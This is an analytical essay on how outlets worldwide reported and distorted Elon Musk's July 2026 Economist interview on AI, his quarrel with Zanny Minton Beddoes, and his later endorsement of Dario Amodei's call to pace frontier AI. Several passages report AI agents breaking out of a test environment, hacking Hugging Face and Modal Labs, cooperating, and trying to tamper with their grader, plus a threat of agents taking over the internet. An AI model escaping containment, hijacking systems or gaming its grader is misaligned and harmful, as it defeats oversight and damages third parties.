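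Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, had a similar doubt. A few days after the interview he posted that he would "modify" Musk's prediction. Money won't matter in 2036, he wrote, "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, traced the remark to an essay that Khosla had published in 2024, *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*

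Khosla's phrase could mean that voters might block the technology, as Minton Beddoes feared. His essay is more about the opposite danger, that governments let AI spread but fail to share the gains, so that a small elite thrives while everyone else struggles. He thinks earlier inventions such as the microprocessor amplified people's brainpower, whereas AI replaces it. He favours a basic income. He expects about five years of rising productivity and cost-cutting, followed by a "deflationary decade". He agrees with Musk that prices will fall, but worries that this could make inequality worse.

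Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who has studied basic income, told Fortune that the people who gain from AI may ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She added that nobody yet knows exactly who will gain. That is a good reason to agree on the payments early, because people are more willing to share gains before they know who will get them. As of June 2026, Congress had no plans for anything like Musk's cheques, according to the Miami Herald.

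All these remedies also depend on people still being in charge. A tax needs a government that can collect it, and shares are worth something only if courts enforce ownership. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related objection in *Dos Capital*, saying that Trammell and Patel implicitly assumed a world that goes on supporting humanity. The objection is stronger against Musk, who thinks people probably won't be in control by 2036, because if he is right, AI will decide whether the cheques keep arriving.

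### Robots and jobs in 2026

The "quasi-infinite economy" needs vast numbers of robots that can do ordinary physical work. Musk wants Tesla's robot, Optimus, to provide 80% of the company's value, and he told Kamath in November 2025 that Tesla would hopefully start making it at scale during 2026. By June, Optimus had run into several production delays, according to Rogelberg. In July, Musk gave Minton Beddoes no production figures and agreed that humanoid robots couldn't yet do assembly jobs.

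About 3.6 billion people work today. Adding ten times today's output with current production methods would take 36 billion more workers, or about 9 billion robots if each one worked around the clock and did the job of four people. Building that many robots would take a century at the rate the world's factories now make cars and other vehicles, which is about 90 million a year.

This estimate is crude and probably too high, since software and ordinary machines would do much of the work, and robots could help build more robots. But building even a tenth as many robots would take ten years at the rate the entire car industry produces cars, and humanoid production in 2026 was far below that rate.

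If AI were already making work optional, employment should be falling. Some research has found a smaller effect on total employment than the boldest forecasts predicted. Young people may be more affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

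American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.1 million job cuts they announced in 2025, or 5%. In the first quarter of 2026 they blamed it for more than 27,000, about twice the previous year's pace. These figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and rely on employers' stated reasons. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or it may stop hiring without announcing any cuts.

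The World Economic Forum projects that 92 million jobs could be displaced worldwide by 2030, according to the Miami Herald. That is less than 3% of the world's jobs, and new kinds of work would replace some of them.

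## How news outlets around the world reported the AI claims

Most people who heard about these predictions probably read a few hundred words about them and never watched the 90-minute video. Outlets often stated the predictions with more certainty than Musk had. Some also attributed to him words that Minton Beddoes had used in her questions, and at least two sites published a "transcript" full of answers he never gave.

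Twenty reports from 23 to 29 July 2026 show how this happened. They came from five searches in early December, four in English and one in Chinese, so the sample leans heavily towards those languages. Ten of the reports are in Chinese, four in English and two in Spanish, with one each in Italian, Hungarian, Thai and Russian. None is in Arabic or an Indian language. The sample is too small to show how common a mistake was worldwide or how many people read it. Some reports copy others, so an error that appears in three of them may be one person's mistake.

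### "May", "sum" and "control"

Musk said that AI "may" exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years. At least seven of the 20 reports kept "may" or an equivalent, and 11 others used "will" or "exceeds" instead. Four of the seven also used "will" elsewhere.

Some headlines stated Musk's prediction without a hedge, and lack of space doesn't explain why. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, an article for the British magazine Business Matters, used "will" in the headline but the shorter word "may" in the description. On 27 July the Hungarian newspaper Népszava used *meghaladja* (exceeds) in its headline, *Elon Musk: Az AI öt éven belül meghaladja az emberiség teljes intelligenciáját* (2026). Six days later, its commentary *Kié lesz az MI által teremtett jövő?* (2026) used *meghaladhatja* (may exceed), which is only three letters longer.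 In Chinese, a single character, 或 (may), is enough, and the Global Times used it in the headline of an article reposted by the portal Sina, *马斯克预测5年内AI或超越人类* (2026). The Global Times also kept Musk's remark that five years was his guess.

Several outlets also left out "the sum", which made Musk's claim much milder. Gizmodo wrote that Musk "insisted" AI will exceed human intelligence in five years. *Elon Musk all’Economist* (2026), which the Italian aggregator Zazoom copied from the site DayItaliaNews, refers to AI surpassing "man". Anyone who saw only these headlines would think Musk had given AI until 2031 to become smarter than any one person, but in January he had said this would happen by the end of 2027 at the latest. The headlines also made him sound more certain than he was.

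The Chinese reports were more accurate on this point. Eight of the ten kept "the sum" or "all humanity", although five of those eight stated that AI "will" exceed it. The earliest was *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), from the technology site IT Home.

Two outlets changed the meaning of Musk's prediction. Advanced Television replaced intelligence with "AI compute", which someone could check by counting chips. Népszava said Musk meant knowledge, behaviour, culture and anything else that belongs to human intelligence. He had not given that definition, and counting chips could not test a prediction based on it.

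At least six reports presented Musk's answer about whether humans would be in control as an answer about control of AI. IT Home wrote that humans were unlikely to keep controlling AI. The Argentine outlet iProfesional wrote in *Elon Musk predijo cuándo los humanos perderán el control total* (2026) that people would lose "total control" of it. The Global Times wrote that Musk thought AI was very likely to get out of control.

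The mistake is understandable, because less than a minute before the question Musk had called it vanity to think he could control a super-genius AI. IT Home printed that remark after the prediction, as if it were his explanation. But the mistake changes what would make Musk's prediction correct. OpenAI disclosed that same week that its models had broken out of a test environment, so readers of these reports could reasonably have thought the ten-year prediction was already coming true, even though people still ran every government and large company. Gizmodo kept the broader meaning, with humans no longer "in charge of the world".

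In Colombia, Semana's *Los humanos probablemente ya no estarán a cargo* (2026) presented its headline, "Humans will probably no longer be in charge", as a quotation, but Musk never said that sentence. It is still one of the best summaries in the sample of what he meant, because it includes "probably" and refers to the right kind of control.

The change to Musk's remark about the stop button had the most awkward consequences. He had said that "at times" he thought "perhaps" people "probably" shouldn't press it. The financial news agency Cailianshe, in the headline of *AI浪潮势不可挡？* (2026), reported him as saying that people shouldn't press the "pause button". A pause, unlike a stop, is temporary, so when Musk backed a slowdown in September, anyone who had read the headline would have thought he had reversed himself. His actual words in July had left room for a slowdown.

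| Musk's words | Published version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" | Ingham's headline: AI "will surpass human intelligence within five years" | Loses "may" and "the sum"; "around" becomes "within" |
| The same | Advanced Television: "AI compute will exceed the sum of all human intelligence" | Loses "may"; intelligence becomes compute |
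| The same | Népszava: AI exceeds all of humanity's intelligence, including culture | Loses "may"; adds a definition |
| "I think it is unlikely" that humans will be in control | iProfesional: humans will lose total control of AI | Loses the doubt; society becomes AI |
| The same | Global Times: AI is very likely to get out of control | Keeps the doubt; society becomes AI |
| "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it" | Cailianshe's headline: we shouldn't press the "pause button" | Loses the doubt; a stop becomes a pause |

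Most of the outlets that changed "around five years" to "within five years" did little harm. The new wording rules out 2032, which "around" would allow, but The Economist had made the same change in its own article.

### How 10 to 20% became Musk's new estimate

The 10 to 20% figure came from Minton Beddoes' question. Musk gave no number in reply, but reports in English, Chinese and Russian presented the figure as his current view.

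The English version is in the summary that CEOInterviews.AI published with its transcript of the clip, *Elon Musk on AI*. The summary's first takeaway is "Musk still sees a 10-20% chance". The site says that "every figure links to the moment it was said", and its table links 10 to 20% to 1:53 in the clip, but the interviewer is speaking at that moment, as the site's own transcript shows.

Chinese reports moved in steps toward presenting an old estimate by Musk as a new one. On 23 July IT Home correctly dated the estimate, a 10% to 20% chance of AI ending humanity, to March 2025 and made clear that in the interview the figure was part of a question. The financial site Wallstreetcn then wrote, in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), that Musk "did not deny" the risk when asked about it. That is true, but a subheading in the same article put the five-year forecast next to "probability of ending humanity 10% to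 20%", as though he had just given both.

The technology site Mydrivers also wrote on 24 July that Musk had not denied the danger. Its article and Wallstreetcn's contain the same sentence about how often Musk had warned that AI might end humanity, so one probably copied the other or both used the same source. By 26 July, Sina had published the Mydrivers text, by way of another site, DoNews, under the headline *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), or "AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity!" The headline left out the lower end of the range and the question.

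A day later, *马斯克对《经济学人》承认* (2026), an article by a group called TOP创新区研究院, appeared on the site Huxiu. The summary at the top said Musk had "admitted" that AI carries a 10 to 20% risk of extinction.

APN's Russian-language article *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту"* (2026) reported that the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, was struck by how high the probability in Musk's forecast was. She did call it high, but she had just supplied it herself. The article also reported Musk's answer, that the universe will end one day anyway.

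Other accounts correctly presented the 10 to 20% figure as an earlier estimate of Musk's. The Global Times wrote that Minton Beddoes was citing an old remark and that Musk replied only that there was still a risk. On the evening of publication, a user of the American forum Free Republic posted a summary of the clip, which said Musk had "previously estimated" 10 to 20%.

This error changes the meaning more than leaving out a "may" does. If Musk had repeated his estimate after another year of rapid progress in AI, it would mean that nothing that year had changed his mind about the danger. He didn't tell Minton Beddoes whether he had raised his estimate, lowered it or stopped believing in such numbers.

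### How the rocket became a headline

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with those odds. He answered, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it", and added that people could only try to make the bad outcome less likely.

IT Home translated all of this, including the condition, but its headline had Musk saying that the fatal risk of AI was "worth taking", which he hadn't said. About an hour later the financial site JRJ published a rewrite, which it labelled as AI-generated, under the title *马斯克称愿担AI致命风险，五年内AI将超人类智慧并带来全民富足* (2026). This headline said Musk was "willing to bear" the risk. JRJ's version left out the rocket remark and had no other remark that could support the headline, but it included Tesla's second-quarter capital spending of $5.8 billion.

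Wallstreetcn put the rocket in its headline, which in English reads roughly, "AI may wipe out humanity, but like a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding, I'd still get on and enjoy the ride!" The headline combines three parts of the interview. The 20% is the top of the range in Minton Beddoes' question, and "I'd still get on" comes from Musk's answer of "yes". Musk had said "enjoy the ride" more than a minute earlier, about the progress of AI and robots in general.

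Wallstreetcn called the comparison vivid and credited it to Musk, though Minton Beddoes made it. It also cut the condition about not being able to do anything from Musk's answer, which then runs straight from "yes" to making the bad outcome less likely. The cut turns an ambiguous answer into a statement that he would happily take a one-in-five chance of being blown up.

A Chinese finance account, 财经会议圈, went further and attributed statements to Musk that are not in the interview. Sina carried its article on 26 July, and the Taiwanese finance site cnyes published the same text in traditional characters as *馬斯克* (2026). The article is laid out as an interview, first in Chinese and then in what the account calls a transcript of the original English. The English text is only about a thousand words long, though the conversation lasted nearly an hour and a half. The added statements include an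 answer to the rocket question, "Yes, I would get on", a claim that "even if we paused, others would keep advancing AI", and a 2028 target for landing people on Mars.

The text follows the order of the real conversation fairly closely, so somebody probably turned a summary into dialogue, perhaps with AI. It is the worst item in the sample because it looks like the English transcript a careful reader would use to check the Chinese. It also invents a much better argument for Musk's claim that nobody could stop AI, which is that rivals would carry on. In the real interview, his evidence was mostly about himself.

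### Where the mistakes came from

Some of the omissions in the coverage began at The Economist. It left "unlikely" out of the clip's title and wrote in the description that Musk "expects" AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. A journalist who read only the title and description would not have seen "may" or "unlikely". The magazine's written article was more careful and did not include the 10 to 20% figure.

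Machine transcripts caused other problems. One transcript of The Economist's full recording has no speaker names and sometimes runs a question and its answer together. In it, Musk suggests that AI companies "recommend poisoning" to deal with security problems, and says what should happen "if New Relic is very dangerous". New Relic is an American software company, and he was presumably talking about a new release. The clip has a "global thermonuclear war" that might prevent abundance, but this transcript has "a massive global pandemic" followed by a stray "war".

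These errors don't seem to have spread. IT Home and Wallstreetcn both wrote of a global nuclear war, so they probably worked from the clip or someone else's report of it.

CEOInterviews.AI named the speakers in its transcript of the clip but got some of them wrong. It attributed Musk's account of creating OpenAI as a counterweight to Google to the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, which makes her appear to have founded the company. Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript has similar errors. It attributes her question "Why haven't you done this yet?" to Musk, after he describes his plan for regular safety calls. It also has him say that everyone seems to have decided AI is inevitable, which was her description of him.

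Translation changed the meaning of at least one joke. Musk said of Anthropic's staff that the road to hell is "mostly paved with bad intentions", with "a few well-intentioned paving stones". Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation used the standard proverb instead, in which the road is paved with good intentions, and then added that a few people do mean well. Musk was praising the staff, but a Chinese reader might well take the translated remark as a warning about them.

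APN translated "let's enjoy the ride" as a Russian stock phrase, "relax and enjoy it", about putting up with something you can't prevent. That is close to what Musk meant, but APN presented it as advice to everybody, while Musk had called it his own philosophy.

Translators also differed in how they handled Musk's slip about chimpanzees, whose intelligence he had compared with AI's instead of with people's. Wallstreetcn translated it literally, so the Chinese version makes no sense either. The Taiwanese magazine Money Weekly, in *馬斯克描繪10年後無勞動時代* (2026), corrected it inside quotation marks without telling its readers. The Global Times avoided the problem by paraphrasing the faulty half correctly and quoting only the second half, about chimpanzees being in charge.

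Correcting the slip helps the reader, and even the silent correction conveys Musk's meaning. But Money Weekly also misquoted him elsewhere. It opened with a quotation in which work "in the traditional sense" stops being necessary for survival within ten years, while Musk had said only that work would be optional and gave no date. It also printed the English phrase "Extreme Abundance" as if it were his, although it gave his actual phrase, "amazing abundance", a few lines later.

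His answer to the control question, "I think it is unlikely", gave translators a different problem, because taken literally it means that people will stay in control. Wallstreetcn avoided this problem in its article by changing the question to whether humans will still be in control in ten years, which Musk then calls unlikely. The transcript further down the same page has the original question and so contradicts the article.

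Some outlets also got the timing wrong. TOP创新区研究院 and 财经会议圈 both dated the interview to 23 July, the day it was published, which would mean Musk recommended that everyone enjoy the ride after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Pakistani newspaper The News International built its whole article, *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), around the timing. It correctly reported that he had recorded the interview the day before the disclosure, but the line under the headline wrongly says The Economist released it a few hours before the disclosure rather than after.

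### What the outlets led with

Only Chinese-language outlets put China in their headlines. TOP创新区研究院 led with American chip restrictions and described Musk as "admitting" that China would be the leader once it could make everything itself. The invented transcript ran under a headline that China "will eventually lead". These headlines again turned the interviewer's words into a firm prediction by Musk. In the interview, Minton Beddoes concluded that "they will be the leaders", and Musk answered that there was "a good chance that they are the leaders at some point".

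Even so, only two of the ten Chinese-language reports led with China. IT Home, JRJ and Cailianshe led with Musk's view that nobody should stop AI and that it would bring abundance for all. 席 led with what the predictions would mean for ordinary people's jobs, income and savings. Unusually, he also compared Musk with other forecasters, telling readers that AI researchers disagree widely about dates and are usually more cautious than Musk.

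American outlets focused more on money and politics. Lichtenberg, in Fortune, led with the end of money. Gizmodo briefly covered the AI predictions as things Musk had said before, and spent most of its article on his politics and temper. In Britain, the angle varied with the readership. Ingham considered what the forecast meant for small firms deciding whether to adopt AI now, and The London Economic's *Elon Musk brands journalist ‘a traitor’ after his car-crash interview* (2026) led with his attacks on Minton Beddoes.

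The two Latin American reports led with the loss of control. The Thai news agency Infoquest led with a warning in its headline, *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026), which means "Elon Musk warns! AI smarter than humans in 5 years". But the article describes Musk as confident and hopeful, and it has one of the most accurate quotations in the sample, with both "may" and "the sum of all human intelligence".

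In Ukraine, InternetUA's *The Economist розкритикував прогнози Маска про ШІ* (2026) covered The Economist's editorial about the interview, which criticised Musk's fatalism, rather than the interview itself. InternetUA wrote that Musk expects AI to make people powerless in about five years. This conflates his prediction that AI will exceed all human intelligence in about five years with his prediction that people will lose control in about ten.

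The Italian daily Il Foglio recommended the interview in *Elon Musk's version* (2026) but asked readers to separate Musk the entrepreneur, whom it considered worth studying, from Musk the politician, whose views it called "often reprehensible". The English version was labelled "Translated by AI".

What an outlet covered probably depended more on its type than on its country. Investors' sites wrote about risk and Tesla, and a magazine for small businesses wrote about small businesses. One or two articles per country are too few to show what each country cared about.

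Musk's plan for rival companies to test each other's models was the part of the interview that someone could have acted on that same week. None of the 20 reports mentioned it in a headline. The closest was the headline on the invented transcript, which included a call for China and the United States to regulate AI together.

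## The quarrel after publication and the public response

Fortune put Musk's testing plan in the headline of *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026), published on the afternoon of 23 July. But within two days Musk was attacking Minton Beddoes on X, and much of the English-language coverage had shifted to his attacks and the political half of the interview.

In that half, they argued about what Musk had done in Washington and what he posts about Europe. He had led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and he insisted that its cuts to foreign aid had killed nobody. Minton Beddoes had some sympathy for changing the aid system, but thought such sudden cuts had almost certainly caused deaths. She said he supported Europe's far right, including fringe parties, and he replied that he supported "the normal people",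 who want secure borders, safe cities and sensible spending. He expected civil war in Britain if current trends continue because, he said, a fast-growing group there holds beliefs "antithetical to Western beliefs". She thought he greatly exaggerated Europe's problems and was making them worse by backing people with fascist tendencies. They agreed that Europe needs secure borders and that Britain shouldn't imprison people for social media posts. When she said that some people loathe him because he intervenes in European politics, he replied that he didn't care, and that people hated her and the media far more.

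### Musk's posts about Minton Beddoes

Musk's first insult was to call Minton Beddoes a "woke NPC". An NPC, or non-player character, is a computer-controlled video game character, and as an insult it means someone who repeats opinions without thinking. *Toys out the pram! Elon Musk brands journalist 'a traitor'* (Tom, 2026) dates the insult to the day after the interview, which presumably means Friday 24 July, the day after publication.

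By Saturday 25 July Musk had gone further, writing of Minton Beddoes, "She is a traitor to the West, plain and simple," according to Kaur's CNN article *Who is Elon Musk calling a ‘traitor’?* The broadcaster Mehdi Hasan replied on X that day. He described her as "a posh white woman, centrist, daughter of an army officer", apparently to show how unlikely a traitor she was, and added, "Totally normal response from a normal guy." Over the same weekend Musk wrote that anyone who doesn't love America is a traitor, and so is anyone who opposes "remigration", the far right's term for sending immigrants back to where they or their families came from.

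"Traitor" was the more serious insult because Kaur found that Musk had, in recent weeks, repeatedly posted or shared versions of a far-right slogan, "first the traitors, then the invaders", which means attacking people who support immigration before attacking immigrants. One post he shared used the slogan to explain why the hero of *Citizen Vigilante*, a new film, spends the first half of it murdering white people. In the interview, Minton Beddoes had told Musk that putting the film on X was irresponsible because it glorified the murder of a Muslim immigrant family. When Musk called her a traitor, he used the slogan's word for the people to attack first, though Kaur did not report that he urged anyone to harm her.

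Thomas Main, a political scientist whom Kaur interviewed, pointed out that the American constitution defines treason narrowly, as waging war on the United States or helping its enemies. The founders did this partly to stop political factions from using the charge against each other.

Minton Beddoes does not seem to have answered either insult in public. The Economist's own criticism was about Musk's opinions on AI, which its blurb for the podcast episode said "lead us to some troubling conclusions".

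### A meltdown or a lecture

Gizmodo made the critics' case at length, arguing that Musk was used to podcasters who are his fans and struggled as soon as a journalist asked ordinary follow-up questions.

The exchange about aid is the best evidence for this. Minton Beddoes said that if the money for HIV drugs stops overnight, people who can't get them will die. Musk answered that the Gates Foundation and other donors could have paid instead. He then insisted that zero people had died, and said that if those donors hadn't acted, they were "equally responsible". The point about donors concerns who should share the blame for any deaths, and isn't evidence that there were none.

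Herbert (2026), in *Elon Musk destroyed over anti-London misinformation in Economist interview*, focused instead on the exchange about crime. Minton Beddoes, who lives in London, said it was "a much safer city than any city in the United States". Musk, who had not been to Britain for a few years, told her that she lived a cloistered existence and offered to take her on a tour of the country, but gave no crime figures. London has about one murder a year for every 100,000 people, while New York, one of the safer big American cities, has three or four. Minton Beddoes still overstated her case a little, because some small American cities go years without a murder.

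Gizmodo's favourite moment is weaker evidence. Musk said that more people die from heat in Europe than from guns in America, and asked why Minton Beddoes wasn't writing about air conditioning. She told him it had been on The Economist's cover the week before. His claim about deaths was roughly right, since heat has killed around 50,000 to 60,000 Europeans in several recent summers and guns kill about 45,000 Americans a year. But Europe has many more people than America, and Musk had changed the subject from murder.

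Conservative American sites treated the same arguments as a victory for Musk. Garcia (2026) wrote in The Blaze article *'False and misleading and nonsense'* that Musk "took over the interview", and the headline described him as crushing the editor. In *Elon Musk Flips The Script On Leftist Editor-In-Chief*, Berrien praised Musk's reply about who is loathed.

Wanda Watt, a pseudonymous columnist for the South African site Daily Friend, made a better argument than either. She thinks Musk is the greatest South African since General Smuts, the country's wartime prime minister, but her complaint doesn't depend on her admiration for him. Watt argued that an interviewer can ask questions as savage as she likes, but if she argues for her own views, she loses her impartiality and makes the audience listen to opinions it didn't ask for.

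Minton Beddoes did argue for her own views. She called some of the people Musk supports "really quite vile" and explained what The Economist stands for. But Musk kept asking for her opinions, including whether he should have done anything differently over Starlink, whether prison was an appropriate punishment for social media posts, and which of his three principles sounded terrible to her. Refusing to answer would have made her look evasive. The Economist is also an opinion magazine, so its editor cannot pass for a neutral moderator when interviewing Musk.

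Watt objected to how Minton Beddoes behaved, while Gizmodo objected to what Musk said. It is possible to agree with both.

People who mainly care about AI have a different reason to be disappointed. Minton Beddoes spent about 20 minutes of the hour-and-a-half interview on Europe, even though Musk thinks humans will probably not be in control in ten years. She asked him how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether he would sell his robots or keep them, but moved on without an answer to either question.

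### Hope for AI and gloom about Europe

Some of the time spent on Europe was relevant to AI, because Minton Beddoes used it to ask whether Musk's view of the future was coherent. She said he had just described an extraordinary transformation within ten years, yet was also taking part in the worst kind of tribalism on social media. She called these "two very different views of the world".

"I don't think they're inconsistent," Musk said, but he didn't explain why. When the interviewer asked about his motives, he defended himself against the charge of racism. The Economist's article concluded that it was "unclear" how his dark vision of the future outside America fits with his hopes for AI.

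Musk came closest to an explanation at the end, when he said the AI and robot revolution would arrive before civil war in Britain, in about ten years rather than 20. Minton Beddoes suggested this probably made their political argument less important. She hoped benign, all-powerful AIs would prevent such a war.

But this order makes the two forecasts harder to reconcile. Musk had told her that people move to Europe because its welfare states offer a better standard of living than they have at home. He also expects that by 2036 anyone will be able to have anything they can think of. If that includes people in poor countries, they would lose the main reason he gives for moving about ten years before the civil war he predicts. And if AI is in charge by 2036, a British civil war in 2046 could happen only if AI allowed it.

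Musk could reply that the war would be about beliefs, which abundance wouldn't change, or that present trends lead to civil war unless AI changes them. Either reply would remove the contradiction. The second wouldn't answer Minton Beddoes' question about his motives, because he would still be putting a great deal of effort into preventing a war that he expects AI to make irrelevant.

### How far the quarrel displaced the AI claims

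Later English-language headlines were mostly about the quarrel. Raw Story published *Elon Musk ridiculed for multi-day meltdown after contentious interview* (2026) in the early hours of 26 July, British time. Later that day, Hindustan Times' *Who is Zanny Minton Beddoes?* (2026) led with the "traitor" post, and IBTimes UK's *'You Are Loathed Far More Than I Am'* (2026) led with the exchange about who is hated. On 27 July, Snow's *Elon Musk Clowned On His Own Platform Following Meltdown After Interview* (2026) covered the mockery of Musk on X. On 28 July, IBTimes UK's *'They Hate You'* (2026) returned to the exchange about who is hated.

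Some later articles did not mention AI. Kaur's, from 30 July, lists the far right, anti-Muslim rhetoric and aid cuts as the subjects on which Minton Beddoes challenged Musk. Watt's column of 1 August also omits AI.

Non-English newspapers kept covering Musk's AI claims for longer than the English-language press did. Népszava led with the five-year forecast on 27 July, and Il Foglio published a long article about his technological predictions the next day.

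These examples show that the quarrel dominated some of the coverage, but not how much, because the articles a search finds depend on whether one searches for the insult or the forecast.

View counts would be better evidence, but the only one available is for the AI claims, not the quarrel. The ten-minute clip, *Elon Musk on AI*, had 255,866 views by 27 July. The AI claims therefore had their own audience, though it was tiny compared with Musk's 240 million followers, who could see his posts about Minton Beddoes. Many of those followers will have missed the posts, and some accounts are inactive or automated, so the two numbers don't show how many more people saw the quarrel.

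### Who answered the AI forecasts

Few prominent people seem to have replied to Musk's AI forecasts as a whole. Vinod Khosla and some economists answered the part about money. Neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus, who offered in 2024 to bet against Musk, appears to have responded to the interview.

LeCun had already given a very different forecast. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he expected AI researchers, "at the very best", to be convinced within five years that they were on "a good path towards human intelligence", but not to have reached it. He thought the problem was almost certainly much harder than people assume. LeCun doubts that AI will match even one person by about the time Musk thinks it may exceed everyone combined, as his five years end less than four months before Musk's.

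On a count of computing operations they could both be right, but not if the test is what people can do with their minds.

The workplace analyst Josh Bersin replied to Musk the following week in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. He objected to Musk's remark that AI will do everything better than humans "apart from being human, perhaps", arguing that being human is the essence of intelligence. He had read Aristotle, Descartes, Kant and William James, and found that they cared less about recalling facts than about judgement, solving problems and dealing with uncertainty.

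Bersin is right that the forecast depends on a definition Musk never gave. But people can test a machine's judgement and problem-solving, and nothing in Bersin's list rules out AI becoming better at both. If intelligence also requires being human, then by definition no machine could ever exceed it, but AI might still become able to do the mental work people do now.

Il Foglio's article was unusual in considering all of Musk's AI predictions together. The paper generated the article with its own AI system from a long prompt by its editor. Il Foglio advised readers not to take 2036 literally, because Musk often gets his timing wrong and later achieves things people had dismissed as impossible. It credited him with "a formidable theory of supply" but considered him much weaker on institutions, arguing that democracies would have to decide who pays and who controls the machines long before everyone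 is rich.

Il Foglio also warned against dismissing all of Musk's predictions about technology as nonsense because his politics are repugnant. The warning is fair for chips, electricity and robots, because his views on immigration have no bearing on whether he is right about them. It is less convincing for the character of AI. Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI should have "good values", and his company decides how to train Grok, so his own values could affect how it behaves.

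## Musk's endorsement of a slowdown in September 2026 and what followed

Musk told Minton Beddoes in July that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". Less than eight weeks later, on 12 September, he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI companies should slow down.

Many people who build AI had already called for a way to slow its development. On 28 July, five days after The Economist published the interview, employees of the leading companies released an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building better AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 people signed on the first day, including Amodei and staff from OpenAI,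 Google and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories a day later in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown. OpenAI similarly said, in a statement Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

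OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more worried. His company's agents had just broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said the companies faced the same prisoner's dilemma as A and B in the earlier table, where each races because the other might.

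### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and said that companies should slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a group of agents that was just as badly behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by hijacking computers on a huge scale, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

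His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with about the same access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
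2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators also matter for the other two steps, because a company that promises to slow down needs a way to prove that it has.

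Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically powerful, and to use it to make them safer.

He thought slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers would have had little to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their dangers was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thought that by 2026, models misbehaved in ways researchers could learn a great deal from.

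A sceptic could use the bacteria comparison against him and argue that if the models of 2023 taught researchers little about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may teach them little about the much more capable ones Amodei is worried about. But the gap is probably smaller this time, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already working together, hacking and trying to get at the program that graded them, all of which would be dangerous in a stronger model.

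Altman answered on X within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, adding that it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Musk's whole response was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

Musk didn't say what Amodei was right about. He had signed the 2023 letter that Amodei thought made little sense, so he may not have agreed with every paragraph. It is fair to read him as endorsing Amodei's main claim, that companies should improve their models more slowly, but not each step.

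### Stopping and slowing

Most of Musk's remarks in July were about stopping AI, which Amodei didn't propose, so they contradict this less than they seem to.

| Musk in July | Amodei in September | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum" | Pacing doesn't mean halting | Yes |
| With a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it" | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Yes |
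| "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't" | Companies and governments should slow down together | Yes, because Musk wouldn't be acting alone |
| "All roads lead to acceleration of AI" | "We must slow the pace" | No |

Amodei holds something close to Musk's first two positions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build it first. But he did not conclude that the speed of AI development was beyond anyone's control.

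When Musk agreed with Minton Beddoes in July that AI was inevitable, he concluded, or came very close to concluding, that there was no reason to slow it down. He therefore changed his position on speed when he endorsed a slowdown in September, though not his position on stopping AI.

He gave no reason in his post. The most likely one is that new information had come out since the interview. He spoke to Minton Beddoes the day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and at the end of August METR published an investigation that found hundreds of agents had taken part.

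Other companies' positions had changed too. In July, a slowdown by Musk alone would have achieved very little. By the time he posted, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they wanted a slowdown, and a company that slows down after two strong competitors gives up much less than one that goes first.

A less flattering explanation is that Musk had little to lose by agreeing. By his own account, SpaceXAI was behind Anthropic, and a limit on the leading companies could give it time to catch up. A slower Anthropic might eventually rent less computing capacity from SpaceX, but Musk could get credit for caution immediately and leave the details to others.

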